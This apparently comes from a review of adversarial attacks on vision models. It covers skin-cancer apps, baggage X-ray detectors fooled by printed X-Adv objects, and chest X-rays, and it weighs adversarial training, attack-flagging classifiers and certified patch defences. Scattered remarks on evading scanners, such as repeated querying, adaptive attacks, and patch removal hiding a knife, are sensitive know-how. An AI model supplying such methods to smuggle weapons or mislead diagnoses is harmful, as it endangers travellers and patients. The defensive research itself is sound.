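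An attacker can also test an app as often as they like. DermoApp answered within seconds, and the other two took two to three minutes per image, so 1,000 attempts on one of the slower apps would take only about 42 hours. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) found that three kinds of attack could reliably make skin classifiers less accurate without access to the model's internals.

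Repeated testing is especially useful because the digital results predicted performance on the apps so poorly. An attacker could try all 11 stickers on an app and keep the best, but someone attacking a checkpoint or a hospital's model would usually have to choose an object from surrogate results alone. The success rates on the apps therefore can't be used to estimate those for X-ray systems, even if the surrogates were equally good.

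Often no health professional sees the skin photograph. ReachMD describes a review of 41 AI dermatology apps, of which 78% were for the public or patients and about 10% for clinicians alone. SkiniveMD is an exception because its maker intends it for health professionals. By contrast, both a radiographer and a radiologist usually see a chest X-ray.

Regulators seem to have checked few of these apps. Dermatology Times reports that a 2026 search found 420 dermatology apps, including 38 that use AI to detect skin cancer. Only 2% of the 420 reported a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. The share could be higher among the cancer apps, because many of the 420 don't diagnose anything.

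The harm from a missed melanoma depends on what the user would have done without the app. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports on a Dutch trial with nearly 20,000 members of a health insurance plan. Over a year, members with free access to an app were no more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer than those without it, but they saw doctors more often about harmless marks. If other apps have similar effects, a tampered camera is probably most dangerous for people who were already worried about a mark and would have seen a doctor if the app hadn't reassured them.

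## Defences and how well they have been tested

The most direct defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means training the model on them. Liu and colleagues tried this and two other defences against their own X-Adv objects. They seem to be the only group to have tested a defence against printed objects in a real baggage scanner. Other groups have developed defences against patches on photographs, some with a mathematical guarantee, but have rarely tried them on X-ray images.

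### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the most damaging altered version of each image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

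Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the pixels and ε for the largest change allowed. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses θ to make that maximum as small as possible. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the usual method approximates it with PGD, the multi-step gradient attack from the chest X-ray studies. Each training step uses PGD to alter a batch of images based on the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

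Adversarial training must keep recomputing the attack because the worst case changes as the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that object A makes a detector miss 80% of knives and object B makes it miss 30%. Training only on A might lower the miss rate with A to 20% but raise the rate with B to 60%. The worst case would have improved only from 80% to 60%, and the next round of training should use B.

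For luggage, the scanner simulator can take the place of free changes to the pixels:

min_θ E[ max_V L(f_θ(B ⊙ g(t(V))), y) ]

As in the X-Adv attack, B is the scan of a bag, V the object's vertices, t the thickness map and g the curve that converts thickness into colour. The smoothness penalty constrains V, much as ε constrains δ. A company can run this procedure against its own detector, or an outside tester can design objects on a surrogate model and give the company the resulting images. In both cases, the simulator adds the object's shadow to an existing scan, so nobody has to print an object for each training image. Printed objects are needed only for a final check in a real scanner.

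The drawback is computing time. Liu and colleagues' timings work out at about seven seconds per image on one graphics card, mostly for the placement search. At that rate, one pass through OPIXray's roughly 7,100 training images would take about 13 hours, and training usually takes many passes. Making a stock of objects in advance takes less computing time, but those objects don't change as the detector learns. Liu and colleagues don't say how often they regenerated theirs.

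### Why training on pixel noise doesn't protect against objects

Most adversarial training uses small changes spread over the whole image. Wu and colleagues tested whether this also protects against attacks that someone could carry out physically. They digitally added patterned glasses frames to photographs of faces and stickers to photographs of stop signs, both designed to fool classifiers. Against strong attacks, the best models trained on small whole-image changes recognised fewer than 40% of the faces and fewer than 50% of the stop signs.

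The training had worked against pixel noise, the attack it was meant for. One face model still had 74% accuracy under noise that reduced an undefended model's accuracy to zero. Wu and colleagues concluded that pixel noise was a poor match for physical attacks. It changes every pixel slightly, while a sticker changes a few pixels a lot.

They then trained models on simulated occlusions. For each photograph, they moved a plain grey rectangle around to find where it raised the loss most, then used gradients to optimise the pattern inside it. In a test with only 40 images, the best model trained this way recognised over 90% of attacked stop signs and all unaltered ones. A face model also held up well against adversarial patches that covered a fifth of the picture. The rectangles didn't look like glasses or the stop-sign stickers, so training examples evidently don't have to match an attack exactly.

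*PBCAT* (2025) extends this type of training to detectors. It combines patches with faint changes to the whole image so that the detector also learns to resist unseen attacks, such as large-area adversarial textures. A Faster R-CNN trained this way detected people with an average precision of 60 and 56 under two texture attacks adapted to the defence.

X-Adv's results also show that training on pixel noise is a poor defence against adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues trained an SSD detector on PGD noise and then attacked it with X-Adv objects in the simulator. Its score fell from 77 to 20 for folding knives and from 87 to 5 for multi-tool knives. An undefended SSD scored 13 on multi-tool knives under attack, so the noise training gave no visible protection there. Liu and colleagues call this defence limited in the paper and say in their conference slides that it "cannot defend" against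 X-Adv.

### Training on random patches and X-Adv objects

Liu and colleagues had more success with two other kinds of training. In the simpler one, they added randomly placed blue or orange patches to copies of the training images and mixed these equally with the originals. This requires no attack, surrogate or simulator. The other was adversarial training on X-Adv objects. These are the mAP scores, with OPIXray for the simulated tests and the commercial scanner for the printed ones:

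| Detector and training | Simulated test, no objects | Simulated test, X-Adv | Scanner test, no objects | Scanner test, X-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM, ordinary training | 74.06 | 23.05 | 91.35 | 33.16 |
| DOAM, random patches | 73.94 | 46.69 | 90.57 | 51.16 |
| SSD, ordinary training | 72.23 | 19.20 | not reported | not reported |
| SSD, training on X-Adv objects | 73.49 | 53.47 | 91.12 | 59.15 |

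(The paper doesn't name the detector in the scanner test of adversarial training. The table assumes it was again an SSD.)

In the simulator, random patches recovered nearly half of the points DOAM had lost, and training on X-Adv objects recovered about two thirds of those SSD had lost. Neither defence noticeably worsened detection on ordinary scans. This is encouraging because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The most resistant face model that Wu and colleagues trained on noise, for instance, recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered faces.

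The defences also partly protected against printed objects, although Liu and colleagues had trained the detectors digitally. This supports using a simulator for defence. In the scanner, random patches recovered only 31% of the drop in DOAM's score, and even the adversarially trained detector scored 32 points lower with the objects than without them. How much adversarial training helped is unknown because there is no score for the same detector without it.

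Results also vary widely between items, which the averages don't show. With printed objects in the bag, random patches raised DOAM's score on utility knives from 3 to 37, but its score on scissors fell slightly, from 66 to 63. The adversarially trained detector scored 89 on scissors but only 18 on utility knives. It isn't clearly the better choice for an airport most worried about utility knives, although the test set is too small to settle this.

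### Did the attack adapt to the defence?

An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A test without one measures protection only against attackers who are unaware of the defence, so it can make the defence look stronger than it is. In the earlier example, the retrained detector would miss 20% of knives when tested with object A, but an attacker who could examine the new detector would choose object B and make it miss 60%.

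Liu and colleagues state that they used different objects for adversarial training and testing, so the detector could not simply memorise the test objects. They don't say whether they designed the test objects against the defended detectors. In the scanner test they probably didn't, because the undefended DOAM's score is identical to the one in their main physical test. This suggests that they reused the same printed objects, which they had designed on an undefended surrogate.

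In the transfer tests, an undefended DOAM averaged 46 against simulated objects designed on other detectors. DOAM trained with random patches scored 47. If the objects used to test the patch-trained DOAM were designed on the undefended one, much of the apparent benefit of the patches could arise because attacks usually work less well on a model they weren't designed on. This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, since the two DOAMs have the same design and objects should transfer well between them. The result for adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because the defended SSD scored 53, compared with 27 to 46 for an ordinary SSD facing objects designed on other detectors.

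An adaptive test would repeat the search for shapes and placements against each defended detector. The simulator makes this fairly easy. The XAD dataset can't replace such a test, because the objects in its scans predate any new detector trained to resist them.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on ordinary photographs of people, using 94 kinds of patch. They found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses". For example, the defence LGS finds and smooths out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it by adding a loss term that favours smooth patches.

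PAD, which finds patches with the help of a large image-segmentation model, remained fairly robust. Zheng and colleagues think this is partly because it is hard to get useful gradients through such a complex model. An attacker could get around this by using a surrogate model or a method that needs no gradients. Wu and colleagues note that stronger attacks soon defeated many earlier defences. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a busy checkpoint.

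Average scores can be misleading even without an adaptive attack, because an attacker would choose the patch that causes the worst result. Across all patches and detectors, a defence called Zmask raised the average precision for finding people from 31 to 57, but its worst result was 6. NutNet, the best defence overall, averaged 77 and never scored below 56.

Most of these defences find the patch and remove it from the picture. Doing the same to an X-ray could help a smuggler. Items in an X-ray overlap without hiding each other, so removing the adversarial object's shadow could also remove a knife in the same line of sight.

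### A classifier that flags attacked images

Liu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 classifier to separate attacked scans from ordinary ones. It doesn't look for knives, but a checkpoint could send any scan it flags to a screener. The attacked training images contained objects from the mesh baseline, the simpler attack in which thicker parts don't look darker. The researchers then tested the classifier on X-Adv objects:

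| Collection | Detector behind the training attacks | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | DOAM | 62.7% | 0.980 |
| OPIXray | LIM | 56.7% | 0.965 |
| HiXray | DOAM | 76.7% | 0.980 |
| HiXray | LIM | 74.7% | 0.989 |

The classifier's low accuracy probably came from a decision threshold that no longer suited the new attack, because the classifier still ranked the images well. Its AUC was 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 98% of the time. The researchers describe a more serious fault, concluding that the classifier "fails to generalize" and stating in their slides that such classifiers can't reach high accuracy.

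Suppose 100 ordinary images score between 0.01 and 0.10, and 100 attacked images score between 0.15 and 0.60, with 20 of them above 0.5. The AUC is a perfect 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only those 20, so its accuracy is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 raises the accuracy to 100% without retraining.

A defender could choose the threshold without seeing the new attack, for example by setting it to flag 1% of ordinary bags. If the scores of ordinary and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 means this threshold would catch about 72% of attacked images. Nearly every alarm would still be false, because attacks are presumably very rare.

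The high AUC may also overstate how well the classifier works. The paper reports no test on scans with unoptimised objects, so the classifier may have learned to recognise any object the simulator added. It might then flag harmless metal parts, or miss a real adversarial object that lacks the simulator's traces. Liu and colleagues tested the two training defences in the scanner, but not this classifier. An adaptive attacker could also try to fool the detector and the flagging classifier together, since both are neural networks with gradients.

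Wu and colleagues consider detecting attacks inherently weaker than resisting them, because a flagged image still has to be classified correctly. This is less of a problem at a checkpoint, where staff can open the bag. Liu and colleagues suggest combining a classifier that flags attacks with adversarial training, but report no test of the combination.

### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular image. This guarantee also holds against adaptive attackers, as long as the attack satisfies the proof's assumptions.

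Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, build on one such method, derandomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. A classifier sees the image many times, each time with everything hidden except one narrow vertical band, and votes on the label. A small patch appears in only a few bands, so it can change only a few votes. If each band is s columns wide and the patch is m columns wide, the patch can touch at most m + s − 1 bands. Each vote it moves from the leading label to the runner-up shrinks the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if

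lead > 2(m + s − 1)

An image 100 columns wide can be classified by a vote among 100 overlapping bands, each 10 columns wide (a band that reaches the right edge continues on the left). A patch 5 columns wide can touch 14 bands. Changing their votes can reduce the lead by up to 28, so an answer is certified only if it leads by more than 28 votes. A vote of 70 to 30 for "no pneumonia" is certified because the patch can at worst make it 56 to 44. A vote of 60 to 40 could become 46 to 54, so there is no guarantee, although a real patch might still fail. Two such patches could touch 28 bands and turn 70 to 30 into 42 to 58.

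A robustness certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same under the alterations it covers. If the model misses pneumonia on the unaltered image, it will also miss it on those altered versions.

The proof allows any change inside the patch, so it would also cover an object's shadow in an X-ray image. But it assumes that everything outside the patch stays the same. A real object also changes the scatter around it, and the scanner's software may adjust the contrast of the whole image in response. A certificate for X-ray images would have to allow for both effects.

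Certified defences for detectors also need a limit on the number and size of the patches. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with one patch, the two certified methods scored between 69 and 71, against 32 and 44 for the two detectors without a defence. NutNet scored 86 to 87, but it has no guarantee, so its score applies only to the attack tested. The computing time of one certified method, ObjectSeeker, grows exponentially with the number of patches, which is a serious drawback if an attacker can put several objects in a bag.

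*MRCert* (2026) describes the first masking-based defence that can certify a correct answer for images that already contain a patch when they reach a deployed model. A scanner would need this ability because it has no image of the same bag without the adversarial object. No certified patch defence seems to have been tested on baggage scans.

### Filtered-ViT and medical X-rays

Filtered-ViT adds a filter to derandomised smoothing. The filter replaces each pixel with a value close to those of similar pixels around it, which removes small areas that stand out. A vision transformer then classifies bands of the filtered image, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

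Khanal and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With four adversarial patches, each covering 1% of the picture, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT, an earlier transformer that uses the same voting method without the filter. With a single patch of the same total area, the accuracies were 36.7% and 35.3%, so the filter helps mainly against several small patches.

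Accuracy on unattacked images falls from 85.1% to 67.5% as the patches in the attack test get larger. Patch size shouldn't affect images without a patch, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

The filter may also weaken the guarantee. It can use an attention map, which shows the parts of the image the model relies on most, to set how strongly it weights each pixel. A patch that changes this map could affect pixels elsewhere in the image and so might influence more bands than the formula allows for. Khanal and colleagues don't give a proof that covers this case, and they report no tests with an adaptive attack.

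Filtered-ViT was tested on two radiology images, a chest X-ray and a brain MRI scan, neither of which had been attacked. The X-ray shows a pacemaker, which an ordinary vision transformer mistook for a lung mass in 74% of trials and Filtered-ViT in 36%. On the MRI scan, a harmless distortion that looked like small bleeds misled the ordinary model in 85% of trials and Filtered-ViT in 58%. The paper doesn't explain what varied between trials on the same image.

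According to the abstract, Filtered-ViT reduces such errors "without degrading diagnostic content", but two images aren't enough to establish that. The filter suppresses bright areas with sharp edges, and a real lung nodule can look like that. The paper gives no figures for how well Filtered-ViT finds real disease, so it is unknown whether the filter hides some of it.

Other researchers have tested defences against attacks on chest X-rays, mainly digital ones. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reviews and compares several methods for classifying chest diseases. Pal and colleagues report that chest X-ray models remain partly vulnerable after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that training on pixel noise would offer little protection against an object on the patient. Training on simulated objects might do better, as it did for baggage,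 but nobody seems to have tried this for medical X-rays.
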